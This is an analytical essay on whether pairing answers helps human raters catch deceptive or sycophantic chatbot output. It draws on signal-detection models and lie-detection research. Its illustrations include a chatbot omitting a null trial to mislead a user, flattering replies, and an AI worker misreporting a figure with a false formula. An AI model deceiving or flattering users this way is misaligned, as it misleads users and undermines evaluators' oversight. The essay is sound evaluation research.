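# Whether side-by-side comparison helps people detect deceptive or sycophantic AI answers

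## What raters are asked to judge, and in what format

Companies that train chatbots and researchers who test them rely on people to rate the answers. Raters often accept misleading answers and answers that simply agree with whatever the user already believes. This is consistent with research on human lying, in which people who judge one statement at a time spot lies only slightly more often than chance. Putting an honest answer next to the suspect one might help, because the rater can compare them, but whether it does depends a good deal on the format. Raters may see one answer or two, may or may not know that one of them is honest, and may have to say which answer deceives or only which is better. Studies differ on all of these points, so their results are hard to compare without separating them by format.

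### One question, three answers

Imagine a user who has taken a herbal supplement for anxiety for a month. She writes that she feels calmer and would like to know how good the evidence is. Suppose that three small trials of the supplement found a modest benefit after four weeks, and that one much larger trial found none. A chatbot could reply in any of these ways:

- Honest: "The evidence is weak. Three small trials found a modest benefit, but a much larger one found none. You may feel calmer for other reasons."
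- Deceptive: "Three separate clinical trials found that it reduces anxiety. The benefits appeared after about four weeks."
- Sycophantic: "It sounds as though you have found what works for you, and you were right to trust your instincts. The research backs you up."

In a single judgement, the rater sees the user's message and one of these answers, then classifies or scores the answer. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) used scores, with 20 annotators rating chatbot dialogues from 1 (least deceptive) to 5 (most deceptive). The deceptive answer about the supplement is hard to detect in this format because every sentence in it is true, and only a rater who already knows about the large trial would notice the omission.

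In a paired judgement, the rater sees two answers together and says which one has the property in question. The task is a forced choice if the rater has to pick one answer and cannot reply "neither" or "both". A mixed pair contains one honest answer and one that is deceptive or sycophantic. Suppose the honest answer mentions a large trial with a null result and the deceptive answer omits it. The rater learns from the pair that there may have been such a trial, but because the answers are unlabelled and nothing else confirms either one, the rater can't rule out that the chatbot made the trial up.

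With a labelled reference, the experimenter tells the rater that one answer is honest, and the rater only has to judge whether the other differs from it in a way that matters. This is much easier, but it requires an answer already known to be honest, and evaluators often lack one.

### What counts as deceptive, sycophantic or mistaken

From here on, a deceptive answer means one that a developer, an instruction or a training process has shaped to make the reader believe something false, whether through false statements or misleading framing. This closely follows a behavioural definition that Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) adopt in *From Hallucination to Scheming* from earlier work by Park and colleagues, in which deception is output that systematically induces or maintains false beliefs in the people who receive it. That definition doesn't depend on what happens inside the model. *Beyond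 Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) uses a stricter one, in which a deceptive model shows a correct "belief" in one context and strategically gives a false answer in another, to serve a goal of its own.

Shi and colleagues also sort deceptive output by mechanism: fabrication (stating false content), omission (leaving out relevant truths) and pragmatic distortion (misleading through the framing or emphasis of a technically true statement). The deceptive answer about the supplement combines omission with distortion. Of the 50 existing benchmarks they reviewed, all tested fabrication, nine tested omission, and only three touched on distortion. Published test material therefore leans towards answers that contain outright falsehoods. This matters for side-by-side comparison because an honest answer openly contradicts a fabricated one but mostly just contains more than a selective one.

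A sycophantic answer shifts towards what the user believes or wants to hear, at the expense of accuracy or sound advice. A rater cannot see that shift in a single answer. If a chatbot praises a supplement to a user who believes in it, the rater would ideally also see what the same chatbot tells a user who thinks the supplement is nonsense. At the very least, the rater needs the user's message, because "the research backs you up" is flattery only if the user had already expressed a view.

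Researchers disagree on where sycophancy begins. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, reviewed 70 papers and found that the word covered two broad families of behaviour: deference to the user's position, such as giving up a correct answer under pressure, and deference to the user as a person, such as praise. They then had 106 experts rate 24 short descriptions of AI behaviour from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Deference to the user's position scored about the same whether it was open (1.13 on average) or subtle (1.20). Unwarranted praise, an open form of deference to the person, averaged 1.74, while subtle forms such as softened feedback or a deferential tone averaged 0.14, which is close to neutral. The experts rated descriptions, not actual answers, so these figures don't measure how well anyone detects sycophancy. But they suggest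 that a rater who passes a subtly flattering answer in a detection test may have noticed the flattery and not regarded it as a fault.

An honest mistake is a false answer that was not shaped to mislead. *LH-Deception* (2025) gives two examples from a simulated work project, in which one AI model did tasks over many rounds and another audited its reports. The auditor classed a small arithmetic slip in one round as non-deceptive. In another round, the worker reported an important number at ten times its true value and cited a false formula to justify it, which the auditor classed as serious falsification. A human expert who spent three hours on the 16 rounds disagreed with only one of the auditor's verdicts. These two cases are easy to classify because the second error is large, convenient and backed by a fake justification, but most errors are harder to classify.

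### Why the text does not settle intent

The supplement case above extends an example from Shi and colleagues, who consider a model that falsely assures a user there is "strong clinical evidence" that a supplement helps with anxiety. They describe three possible causes. The model may lack accurate information and produce a plausible continuation. It may have access to mixed evidence but go along with the user's apparent belief because training rewarded agreement. Or it may be pursuing an objective that the false belief serves, such as keeping the user engaged. Because the output is identical in all three cases, a rater can check the claim against the evidence but cannot tell from the text which process produced it.

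Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, extends this point with a thought experiment. A system flips one coin to decide whether it will trade on insider information and another to decide whether it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time it announces that it will trade and will not admit it. The system did not choose the concealment for its effect on anyone, even though the result looks like deceit. Shkolnikov reserves "deceit" for cases with an intent to mislead, and argues that evidence for it has to come from the mechanism, for example from whether the model favours a falsehood more when the falsehood is advantageous.

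This is less of an obstacle in a rating study, because the experimenter can establish which answers are deceptive, either by controlling how the model produces them or by checking them against known facts, and then ask raters a question they can answer from the text. *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) took roughly this approach. Its annotators were instructed to call a response deceptive if it would leave the reader with a misleading or incorrect impression, even if each statement in it was technically true, and not to infer intent. By that standard, the three-trials answer is deceptive whatever the chatbot's motives. But the annotators also saw the model's reasoning trace, the text it writes before its final answer, which the researchers marked as unavailable to end users. Their performance is therefore a poor guide to what people catch from the answer alone.

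### Detection questions and preference questions

For a detection question, raters try to find the deceptive or sycophantic answer, while for a preference question they pick the answer that is better, more helpful or more trustworthy. Much of the evidence on paired AI answers comes from preference questions, partly because developers already collect such preferences to train their models.

The two questions can lead the same rater to choose different answers. Someone with anxiety might recognize that one of the answers about the supplement is flattery and still prefer it because it is kinder. A vote for the flattering answer therefore does not prove that the rater was fooled. Nor does a vote for the honest answer prove that the rater noticed the other answer's false claim about the research, because they may have rejected that answer only for being gushing.

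Asad and colleagues used both kinds of question in one project. In the detection task, annotators judged responses one at a time as deceptive, non-deceptive or unclear. In the paired task, they saw two responses to the same prompt and were asked: "Which response is more likely to influence your own thinking or decision?" The researchers wanted to know whether people favour the response with more "commitment", meaning how firmly the model reported that it could defend its answer if challenged. Leaving out ties and pairs with equal commitment, annotators chose the higher-commitment response 37 times out of 47. This is decent evidence that whatever goes with high commitment also influences readers. It cannot show whether comparison helps people detect deception, because an automatic monitor had flagged both responses in every pair as deceptive. The meaning of the preference is also slightly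 unclear, because Asad and colleagues describe it in their main text as the response annotators would be more likely to follow, and a person can feel the influence of an argument without following it.

Detection questions put raters on alert for deception. A forced choice between two answers also reveals that one of them is deceptive, which an ordinary user reading about supplements at home would not know. People who do well on such a test may do considerably worse when they are not looking for deception.

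### Missing a lie for two different reasons

A rater can miss a deceptive answer because it looks just like an honest one, or because it looks somewhat suspicious but not enough to justify an accusation. Psychologists who study detection distinguish these two causes. Sensitivity is how different honest and deceptive answers look to a rater, regardless of how suspicious that rater is in general. The criterion is how suspicious an answer must look before the rater calls it deceptive. Truth bias is the tendency to judge statements honest more often than the evidence warrants, and a rater with a strong truth bias behaves as though the criterion were very high.

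The distinction between sensitivity and criterion matters because the number of deceptive answers caught can be misleading. A rater who labels every answer deceptive catches all the deceptive ones but has no sensitivity. Telling raters to be more careful may lower their criterion, so they catch more deceptive answers but also label more honest ones deceptive, without getting better at telling the two apart.

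### Why evaluators turn to pairs

For *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive answers in software development, two researchers labelled 100 responses against written criteria. In half of the cases, they had to decide whether the model had recognised that a task was infeasible, or its constraints contradictory, and had still given a misleading final answer. Criteria like these narrow down what raters should look for but are less effective at setting a threshold, so raters may still disagree about how misleading a selective summary has to be to count as deceptive.

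Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues (2023), in *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error*, offer a simple model of how raters classify items. Their example is the toxicity of internet comments, but the same steps apply here. A rater notices an item's features, weights them, and adds them up into an overall impression of strength, then compares that impression with a personal threshold. Two people can have the same impression of the sycophantic answer about the supplement, yet one will flag it while the other regards that much encouragement as normal. If both see it next to the honest answer and have to say which is more flattering, their thresholds no longer matter, because each rater compares one impression with another. The threshold in this model corresponds to the criterion in lie detection.

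Comparison may also be easier for raters. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), a paper on testing AI applications, says that pairwise preferences often produce higher agreement than rubric scores from 1 to 5 because they simplify the task, but it takes this from earlier work and did not measure it. Narimanzadeh and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people judge more consistently when they have a shared reference point, and that putting two things side by side draws attention to their differences. In their simulations, pairwise comparisons led to more accurate labels than majority votes in most of the conditions where raters' views of the items varied.

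"Accurate" has a special meaning there, which limits what the result implies about deception. For a subjective quality like toxicity, the researchers treat the average rater's perception as the truth that the labels should recover. But most people can be wrong about whether an answer is deceptive, as they would be if they believed the three-trials answer was a fair summary. Comparing pairs doesn't fix this kind of error because, in the model, it removes differences in raters' thresholds but doesn't change the weights they give to features. If nearly all raters give weight to a feature that should not count, the comparison will reproduce their shared bias. In the toxicity research, the worrying feature was the mention of race or of LGBTQ topics. With chatbot answers, an obvious candidate is a confident tone, since raters who all take confidence as a sign of honesty will agree on the wrong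 answer.

### Two rival expectations

One expectation is that seeing two answers side by side exposes deception. The honest answer about the supplement mentions a large trial that found no effect, and the deceptive one leaves it out. Raters can't see that omission from the deceptive answer alone. With both answers, they will almost certainly wonder why only one mentions the trial, and they will know which claim to check. On this view, the second answer raises sensitivity, in the sense used above.

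The rival expectation is that raters will favor the more persuasive answer when they see the two side by side. The honest answer is hedged, slightly disappointing, and describes the evidence as weak. The deceptive answer gives a number and a timescale without any hedging. A rater who cannot look up the trials has to judge by how the answers read, and the honest one may look evasive beside the confident one. If that effect is strong enough, raters will do worse than chance, identifying the honest answer as the deceptive one more often than not.

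The two expectations, that contrast helps raters and that persuasion prevails, differ most clearly when raters see an unlabelled mixed pair and answer a detection question. A labelled reference removes much of the persuasive answer's advantage because the rater already knows which account to trust. A preference question leaves it unclear what the rater noticed. Both expectations could also be correct under different conditions, with contrast helping when raters can verify the disputed point and persuasion prevailing when they can't.

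A rater who must name one of two answers as deceptive cannot accept both, and so may catch more deceptive answers even if comparing them reveals nothing new about either.

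## What a forced choice changes when ability stays the same

Estimating how much improvement to expect from the forced-choice format alone requires a baseline for how well people judge statements one at a time and a model that converts this baseline into a prediction for pairs. The best baseline comes from research on human liars, which is older and far larger than research on chatbot answers.

### One statement at a time

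Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, pooled 206 documents in which 24,483 people judged statements from 4,435 speakers. In a typical study, about 40 judges watched 16 people speak for just under a minute each. Bond and DePaulo excluded studies in which the judges received training, had aids such as a polygraph, or already knew the speakers. On average, judges were right about 54% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. They correctly classified 61.34% of truths but only 47.55% of lies. Of the 292 groups that gave truth-or-lie verdicts, fewer than one in seven scored above 60%, and the best reached 73%.

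People judge truths more accurately than lies because of truth bias. Groups that caught more lies also tended to accuse more honest speakers (the correlation between accuracy on lies and accuracy on truths was −0.53), so Bond and DePaulo concluded that studies differ mainly in how suspicious their judges are, and much less in how well the judges can tell lies from truths. Similarly, according to the personality research reviewed in *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments*, trusting people have a stronger truth bias but are no worse at detecting lies.

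Warning people doesn't help much either. Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, describes experiments in which suspicion made judges more accurate on lies and less accurate on truths, with no overall gain. He explains truth bias with truth-default theory, which holds that people assume statements are honest until something prompts them to consider a lie. His favourite example is the research assistant who poses as a fellow participant in an experiment and is almost never suspected by the real participants. Asking "Is this a lie?" is itself a prompt, so people who read without one probably catch far fewer than 47% of lies.

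*Lie–truth judgments* (Levine and Street, 2024) contrasts this theory with a rival in which people weigh whatever information seems diagnostic. As *Response* (Stel and van Dijk, 2021) presents the rival account, truth bias may be an educated guess that judges make when they have no good cues, based on the fact that most communication is honest. The disagreement hardly matters for a forced choice, because the question prompts suspicion and raters know that exactly one of the two answers is deceptive. Neither a passive default nor an educated guess can therefore lead them to accept both.

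*A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyses Bond and DePaulo's data using truth-default theory. It focuses on truth bias, the resulting gap in accuracy between truths and lies (the "veracity effect"), and the near-universal practice of showing judges equal numbers of each, which affects overall accuracy. Park and Levine's probability model calculates overall accuracy as the accuracy on truths times the share of truths, plus the accuracy on lies times the share of lies. With Bond and DePaulo's rates, the same judges would score 60% if nine statements in ten were honest, and 49% if only one in ten were. Levine, Clare and colleagues (2014), in *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy*, varied the proportion of truths and lies in three experiments and found a linear effect on accuracy each time.

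A mixed pair always contains one honest and one deceptive answer, so the only fair comparison is with raters who judge answers one at a time from a set that is half honest and half deceptive. Otherwise, raters who judge mostly honest chatbot answers one at a time could score 60% and appear to beat raters who see pairs, while missing more than half of the lies.

Chatbot answers are text, but most of these judges watched video with sound. Bond and DePaulo found that judges did about as well from transcripts as from audio or audiovisual recordings, and better than from video without sound. Judges were also less inclined to believe transcripts than audiovisual recordings, although that finding rests on only five comparisons. If the same holds for chatbot answers, readers will have a somewhat weaker truth bias, and a forced choice will have less bias to remove.

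### From one impression to two

In the standard model, every answer leaves the rater with an impression of how suspicious it is. Some honest answers seem suspicious and some deceptive ones seem fine. The model assumes that impressions of honest answers follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Impressions of deceptive answers follow a bell curve of the same width, with its mean at d′ ("d-prime"), the usual symbol for sensitivity. Bond and DePaulo found a mean d′ of 0.24, at which the two curves overlap by about 90%. They also report an accuracy figure of about 0.40, but it is measured relative to the spread of scores between judges, so using it in the formulas below would inflate the predictions.

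In a single judgement, the rater calls an answer deceptive if the impression exceeds the criterion. To calculate d′, one converts the percentage of lies that raters call lies and the percentage of truths that they call lies into standard deviations on a bell curve, then subtracts the second from the first. For the averages above, 47.55% becomes −0.06 and 38.66% becomes −0.29, so d′ is about 0.23, close to the mean that Bond and DePaulo calculated group by group. The criterion, calculated from the same two numbers, is about 0.17 standard deviations above the midpoint between the curves, and in this model that displacement is the truth bias.

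An unbiased rater would put the criterion at the midpoint, d′/2 from each curve's mean. The rater would then classify both truths and lies correctly with probability Φ(d′/2), where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve below x. A d′ of 0.24 gives 54.8%. Bond and DePaulo made the same calculation and noted how close it comes to the 54.45% that judges in those studies scored. Truth bias therefore barely lowers judges' overall accuracy and mainly affects which mistakes they make.

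In a forced choice, the rater forms an impression of how suspicious each answer seems and picks the more suspicious one. The rater is right whenever the deceptive answer seems more suspicious than the honest one. The deceptive answer's impression minus the honest answer's is d′ on average. Each impression has a variance of 1, and the variances of independent quantities add even under subtraction, so the difference has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2. The rater is therefore right with probability Φ(d′/√2). Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in the standard guide *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give this formula for predicting forced-choice accuracy from single judgements. They also note that a forced choice involves no criterion.

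A rater with a d′ of 0.24 is right in 56.7% of forced choices. The rater's ability is the same as before, but the format helps because the average margin doubles, from d′/2 to d′, while the noise grows only by a factor of 1.4.

A forced choice raises the share of lies caught from 47.6% to 56.7%, but it raises overall accuracy by only a little over two points. About seven of the nine points gained in catching lies come from removing truth bias, since an unbiased single judge would already catch 54.8%. The other two come from having a second impression to compare. The share of honest answers that the rater clears falls from 61.3% to 56.7%, because every wrong choice both misses a lie and labels an honest answer a lie.

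Accusations don't become much more reliable either. When the judges in Bond and DePaulo's studies called a statement a lie, they were right 55.84% of the time, and the forced-choice rater in the model is right 56.7% of the time. Most of the rise in lie detection with side-by-side comparison, from 48% to 57%, comes from taking away the option of believing both answers.

### Impressions that share noise

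These figures treat the two impressions as independent, which is reasonable for two strangers talking about unrelated things but less so for two answers to the same question. A rater who distrusts herbal remedies will find every answer about the anxiety supplement a bit suspicious, and one in a generous mood will judge them all leniently. These biases add noise to a single judgement, since the rater can't easily tell whether the answer or the topic is causing the suspicion. They cancel out when the rater compares two answers, because they raise or lower both impressions together.

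If ρ is the correlation between the two impressions, the variance of their difference shrinks from 2 to 2(1−ρ), and accuracy becomes Φ(d′/√(2(1−ρ))). With the same d′ of 0.24, accuracy is 59.5% when ρ is 0.5 and 64.8% when ρ is 0.8. At a ρ of 0.95, which would probably require two nearly identical texts, accuracy reaches 78%, even though the same raters would score below 55% on single answers. These correlations are hypothetical, but they show that choosing pairs carefully could raise accuracy more than the switch to a forced choice itself.

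The calculation assumes that deceptive answers are usually slightly more suspicious than their honest counterparts. Levine explains the 54% figure differently, by "a few transparent liars". In his account, most people lie well and a small minority usually give themselves away. In an extreme version, one lie in seven would be obvious to everyone and the other six would look exactly like truths. Judges who spotted the obvious lies and called 39% of everything else a lie would come very close to Bond and DePaulo's averages. In a forced choice, they would catch the obvious lie and guess on the other six, giving an accuracy of 57%, almost the same as in the bell-curve model.

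Shared noise would make no difference to these judges. When two answers look equally honest, subtracting one impression from the other leaves no difference to detect, however closely the pair is matched. So the prediction of about 57% holds even under very different assumptions, while the 59.5% and 64.8% figures do not. If most deceptive chatbot answers resemble the three-trials answer, a rater who doesn't know the research may see no faint sign of deception that a comparison could make clearer.

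### When the deceptive answer looks more honest

A positive d′ means that deceptive answers look more suspicious on average, but they may not. Suppose the weaknesses of deceptive answers would produce a d′ of 0.24 by themselves, but persuasive framing makes the same answers look 0.54 standard deviations less suspicious. d′ would then be −0.30. The formulas still apply when d′ is negative, but this value is hypothetical, and only experiments on persuasive style can show whether it is realistic.

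| d′ | Unbiased single judgement | Forced choice, ρ = 0 | Forced choice, ρ = 0.5 | Forced choice, ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 54.8% | 56.7% | 59.5% | 64.8% |
| −0.30 | 44.0% | 41.6% | 38.2% | 31.8% |

When d′ is negative, everything that helped raters when it was positive hurts them. Compared with an unbiased single judgement, a forced choice multiplies the number inside Φ by √(2/(1−ρ)), which is 1.4 for independent impressions, 2 when ρ is 0.5 and 3.2 when it is 0.8. The multiplier is the same whether or not the cue is valid. Comparison therefore makes raters better at finding the deceptive answer if they respond to gaps in the evidence, but more likely to accuse the honest one if they respond to a confident tone and deceptive answers have more of it. The hope that contrast exposes deception and the fear that the more persuasive answer wins both follow from the same formula,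 with d′ positive in the first case and negative in the second.

A forced choice can even make raters less accurate overall while they catch more deceptive answers. At a d′ of −0.30, a single judge with the same truth bias as before would catch about 37% of deceptive answers and clear 51% of honest ones, for an overall accuracy of 44%. In a forced choice with independent impressions, the rater would catch 41.6% of deceptive answers and clear 41.6% of honest ones. Overall accuracy would therefore fall to 41.6%, but an experimenter who counted only the deceptive answers caught would report an improvement.

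Stanislaw and Todorov attribute negative d′ values to sampling error or to people mixing up the response options. A consistently misleading cue would also produce them, but researchers who study human lying disagree about whether such cues exist. In *The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection*, Stel, Schwarz and colleagues (2020) made some participants distrustful. These participants judged honest speakers to be more deceitful than liars, by 0.89 standard deviations in one study and 2.09 in another.

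Levine doubts the result. He argues that the cues people wrongly associate with lying, such as averted eyes, are mostly useless, and that relying on a useless cue pushes accuracy towards chance, not far below it. In his view, accuracy would fall well below chance only if a study had a strongly misleading cue or an unrepresentative set of "mismatched" speakers (smooth liars and awkward honest people). Stel and van Dijk restated the original finding in their reply, and the dispute remains open.

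Levine's objection is persuasive for human speakers in general but applies poorly to chatbots. Mismatches even out across a large and varied group of people, but an evaluation of AI answers may draw on only one or two models. If training has made a model tend to sound surest when it misleads, most of the deceptive answers in the test will share that mismatch, with little to offset it.

### Assumptions that long answers strain

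The calculations assume that d′ is the same in both formats. Memory researchers have tested this by asking people to recognise items both singly and in forced choices. In *Executive function and high ambiguity perceptual discrimination contribute to individual differences*, younger adults judging one item at a time recognised 80% of the items they had seen and falsely recognised 35% of those they hadn't. The formula predicts a forced-choice score of about 81% from these rates, and the participants scored 84%. *Declines in Representational Quality and Strategic Retrieval Processes Contribute to Age-Related Increases* also reports a higher d′ in the forced-choice test. The formula is roughly right in these cases but slightly underestimates forced-choice scores.

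One likely reason is that judges' criteria vary. *Theoretical vs. empirical discriminability*, a paper on eyewitness identification, explains that a d′ calculated from single judgements mixes variation in the memory signal with variation in the criterion. Bond and DePaulo calculated d′ for whole groups, so differences between judges' criteria also count as noise in their figure. If the criterion varied half as much as the impressions do, the underlying d′ would be only slightly higher, at 0.27 instead of 0.24, and forced-choice accuracy would be 57.5%.

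The assumption of equal variance is harder to defend. Stanislaw and Todorov call it particularly suspect, and say that testing it requires graded ratings because yes-or-no verdicts contain too little information. It is probably false for long texts. A deceptive 600-word answer may contain an outrageous fabrication or a single well-placed omission, so deceptive answers are likely to vary more than honest ones in how suspicious they look. Levine's transparent liars are an extreme case of this variation.

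The formula also assumes that raters don't favour either position or use a guessing strategy. Both are more likely when answers are long. A tired rater may read the first answer closely and skim the second, or simply choose the longer one as deceptive. Suppose raters decide a third of the pairs by position alone, and the experimenter has randomised the order. Their accuracy on those pairs will be 50%, and their overall accuracy will fall from 56.7% to 54.5%, which is what Bond and DePaulo's judges achieved with single statements.

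The most doubtful assumption is that the second answer leaves the rater's impression of the first one unchanged. If the honest answer exposes a gap in the deceptive one, d′ rises, and if the confident answer makes the hedged one look evasive, d′ falls. The model can represent either change once someone has measured it but can't predict which will happen. A good score doesn't show whether the second answer changed the rater's impression, since a forced-choice accuracy of 60% could come from impressions that share half their variance or from a real clue in the second answer.

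Few studies have directly tested forced choice with human liars. Of the 384 groups of judges in Bond and DePaulo's analysis, only four made a forced choice, and all four chose between a lie and a truth told by the same speaker.

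## Catching human liars with an honest statement for comparison

Bond and DePaulo pooled those four groups with 66 others whose judges had some acquaintance with the speaker, which they call baseline exposure. In 38 of those 66, the judges had encountered the speaker before judging, and in 28 they judged the same speaker at least eight times. Most research on comparison and human lying concerns this kind of exposure. Typically, a judge sees someone tell the truth and then decides whether the same person is lying about something else. If the experimenter says the first statement is honest, it serves as a labelled reference, but it is about a different matter from the statement being judged.

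### Having seen the speaker before

Bond and DePaulo found 21 experimental comparisons between judges who had prior exposure to a speaker and judges who had none. Judges were right 55.91% of the time with exposure and 52.26% without it. The difference is statistically reliable, but the judges without exposure did worse than the 54% average for the whole literature, so the material may have been unusually hard. Across all the studies, which differ in many other ways, judges with exposure were only 0.9 points more accurate. Adjusting for factors such as the medium and the speaker's motivation raised the difference to 1.5 points.

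Seeing more honest samples from a speaker may make judges more accurate. Caso, Palena and colleagues report in *Observers' performance at evaluating truthfulness when provided with Comparable Truth or Small Talk Baselines* that when Feeley, deTurck and Young (1995) showed judges zero, one, two or four such samples, accuracy rose steadily with the number.

But exposure also makes people more trusting. After Bond and DePaulo's adjustments, judges with exposure called 61.92% of statements honest, compared with 55.31% for judges without it. Bond and DePaulo think this is because people don't like to imply that someone familiar is a liar.

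If half the statements were lies and the adjusted averages for accuracy and trust described the same judges, exposure would have raised accuracy on truths from about 58% to 66% and lowered accuracy on lies from about 48% to 43%. This reconstruction is rough because the two sets of figures come from partly different groups, but it suggests that knowing a speaker can make people better judges overall while they catch fewer lies, which is the reverse of what a forced choice does.

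### Why small talk is a poor baseline

A judge needs a baseline because honest people vary widely in how much detail they give. *How researchers can make verbal lie detection more attractive for practitioners* lists some of the reasons. Socially skilled people give more detail and socially anxious people give less. The amount also depends on how eventful the experience was, how closely the person paid attention and how long ago it happened. So no fixed amount of detail marks a statement as honest. Comparing a statement with an honest one from the same person should remove at least the differences between people.

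Police interviewers have long tried to catch liars by comparing a suspect's behavior during small talk with their behavior when asked about the crime. But innocent suspects also behave differently once the questions turn to the crime.

Hirsch and Wolf (2001) had a similar problem when they studied Bill Clinton's testimony about Monica Lewinsky. They compared 23 minutes in which he denied sexual acts with 11 minutes in which he answered basic questions, such as his name and his attorney's name, and found significant differences in 19 behaviours. When they used five minutes of a fundraising speech to a friendly crowd as the baseline, they found significant differences in 20. Almost anyone would behave differently across these situations, whether or not they were lying.

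A comparable truth baseline is meant to solve this. It is a statement known to be honest that resembles the suspect statement in content, context, stakes, and the thought and emotion it demands. Caso and colleagues describe a real case in which a murder suspect told police in detail what he had done throughout the day of the killing. Police could verify only his account of the morning, and it later emerged that he had met the victim in the afternoon and then killed her. Vrij and Mann (2001) analysed the recording and found that he behaved differently when he talked about the morning than when he lied about the rest of the day.

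### Comparable truths against small talk

Caso and colleagues tested whether ordinary observers benefit from such a baseline. The speakers in their videos had completed a secret mission. They searched a backpack for a key, opened a safe-deposit box and sent an email, then met a confederate who sent them to swap two USB sticks in another room. Half of the speakers later lied about what they had done after the meeting. In the comparable truth condition, every speaker first honestly described what they had done before the meeting. In the small-talk condition, they first gave personal information, such as what their last year at work was like.

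Each of the 73 observers watched ten speakers, five of whom lied. The observers knew that the baseline was always honest, and the researchers told them to look for verbal and nonverbal deviations from it. Observers with the comparable truth baseline were right 56.49% of the time, compared with 47.41% for those with small talk. Sensitivity (d′) was 0.35 with the comparable baseline and −0.13 with small talk. Truth bias was about the same in both groups, so the comparable baseline seems to have helped observers tell lies from truths rather than just making them more suspicious.

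This is the most encouraging result in the literature on baselines, but no group judged the speakers without a baseline, so the experiment can show only that one baseline is better than the other. The comparable truth group did not score reliably above Bond and DePaulo's 54% average, while the small-talk group scored reliably below it. Only about two and a half of the nine points between the groups lie above that average, so small talk may have hurt observers more than the comparable truth helped them.

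The two groups also watched different recordings. Each average therefore depends on only five liars and five truth tellers, and a couple of unusually bad liars in one set could explain much of the gap. Adding observers would not fix this, because they would all judge the same few speakers.

The forced-choice model above shows how a poor baseline can make a judge worse at detecting lies. Suppose the judge subtracts their impression of the baseline from their impression of the target. The difference averages d′ when the target is a lie and 0 when it is honest. Its standard deviation is √(2(1−ρ)), where ρ is the correlation between the two impressions. The judge's sensitivity therefore changes from d′ to d′/√(2(1−ρ)), which is an improvement only if ρ is above 0.5.

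With Bond and DePaulo's d′ of 0.24, an unbiased judge would score 54.8% without a baseline. Subtracting an uncorrelated baseline (ρ = 0) would lower this to 53.4%, while subtracting one with a ρ of 0.8 would raise it to 57.5%. Small talk probably has a low ρ, since the way people describe their jobs is a poor guide to how they would describe a secret mission. A sensible judge would mostly ignore it, but Caso and colleagues told their observers to use it. Added noise alone can't push accuracy below 50%, but the small-talk group's 47.41% was not reliably below chance.

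The same correlation helps more in a forced choice, where the judge scores 64.8% when ρ is 0.8. In both tasks, the judge subtracts one impression from the other. In a forced choice, the difference averages d′ if the first answer is the lie and −d′ if the second is, so the two possibilities are 2d′ apart, compared with d′ when the judge has an honest baseline. Experiments with baselines may therefore understate how well people could judge a well-matched mixed pair.

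### Differences that coders found and observers missed

In *A comparable truth baseline improves truth/lie discrimination* (2022), independent raters coded the details in honest baselines and in the statements that followed. True statements contained more detail than the speaker's own baseline and lies contained less, with significant differences in spatial, visual and action details. Liars showed no sign of adjusting their lies to match the detail in their baselines. A careful reader with both texts could in principle have used this difference to detect lies. In the second experiment, however, a comparable truth baseline did not make untrained observers more accurate, so the improvement in the paper's title refers to the coders' results.

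Observers did worse in *Detecting deception using comparable truth baselines* (2022). Coders again found a difference, with truth tellers adding more auditory and temporal details to their baseline than liars did, but observers missed it. Those who saw a baseline judged honest statements less accurately than those who didn't, and they caught no more lies.

The two papers also differed on which details distinguished lies from honest statements. One found spatial, visual and action details, while the other found auditory and temporal details in an exploratory analysis. An observer could hardly have known in advance which kind to compare.

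Later work casts further doubt on this cue. *Assessing the efficacy of baselining in deception detection* (Bogaard, van de Bovekamp and Colwell, 2024) found no evidence that verbal deviations from a baseline are effective signs of deception. However, in two of the three interview conditions, truth tellers gave more details than liars when they recalled events freely. The amount of detail in a statement was therefore informative even though its distance from the baseline wasn't, as one would expect if the baselines added more noise than they removed.

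*The impact of model statements on verbal differences between truth and lies* (2025) tested adding a model statement, an example that shows speakers how much detail to give. This did not help distinguish truths from lies any better than the baseline did in either of two experiments. Effects that appeared in the first experiment did not reappear in the second, which used spoken statements.

Some other experiments had more favourable results, at least for catching lies. Among 95 police officers who each judged ten interviews, those whose interviews included comparable baseline questions caught more lies. They were no more accurate on truths or overall, and the researchers attributed the effect to a weaker response bias. In two experiments with eyewitnesses to a mock crime, a comparable truth baseline helped laypeople catch more lies and reduced their truth bias, but police officers performed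 at chance with or without it.

Investigators without a separate baseline can often still confirm parts of a statement. Another experiment tested whether this helps by giving participants a mock suspect's alibi, which was entirely true in some cases and false about a critical two-hour period in others. Comparing that period with the rest of the alibi did not make participants more accurate.

A baseline often seems to make people readier to accuse. The police officers in the interview experiment and the laypeople in the mock-crime experiment caught more lies as a result. The observers in *Detecting deception using comparable truth baselines* disbelieved more honest speakers without catching more lies. Caso and colleagues' result is an exception, because their two groups differed in sensitivity but not in bias. However, they compared two baselines with each other, which can't show how either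 one changes a judge's suspicion.

### Weak cues and badly used cues

Observers may have missed what coders found because cues to deception are weak. Hartwig and Bond (2011) attribute errors in lie detection more to the cues than to the people judging them. If honest and deceptive statements barely differ, even a skilled judge will struggle to tell them apart. In a large review by DePaulo and colleagues (2003), only a few of 158 possible cues were related to deception, and most of those only weakly. Caso and colleagues put the average difference for the most diagnostic cues at 0.25 standard deviations. In the bell-curve model, someone who measured a single cue of that size perfectly and relied on it alone would be right only 55% of the time.

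Weak cues would also explain why the coders' results differ from the observers'. The coders' results are averages over many statements, so even a small difference can be statistically significant. An observer judges one speaker at a time, and many honest speakers will happen to give fewer details than they did in their baseline.

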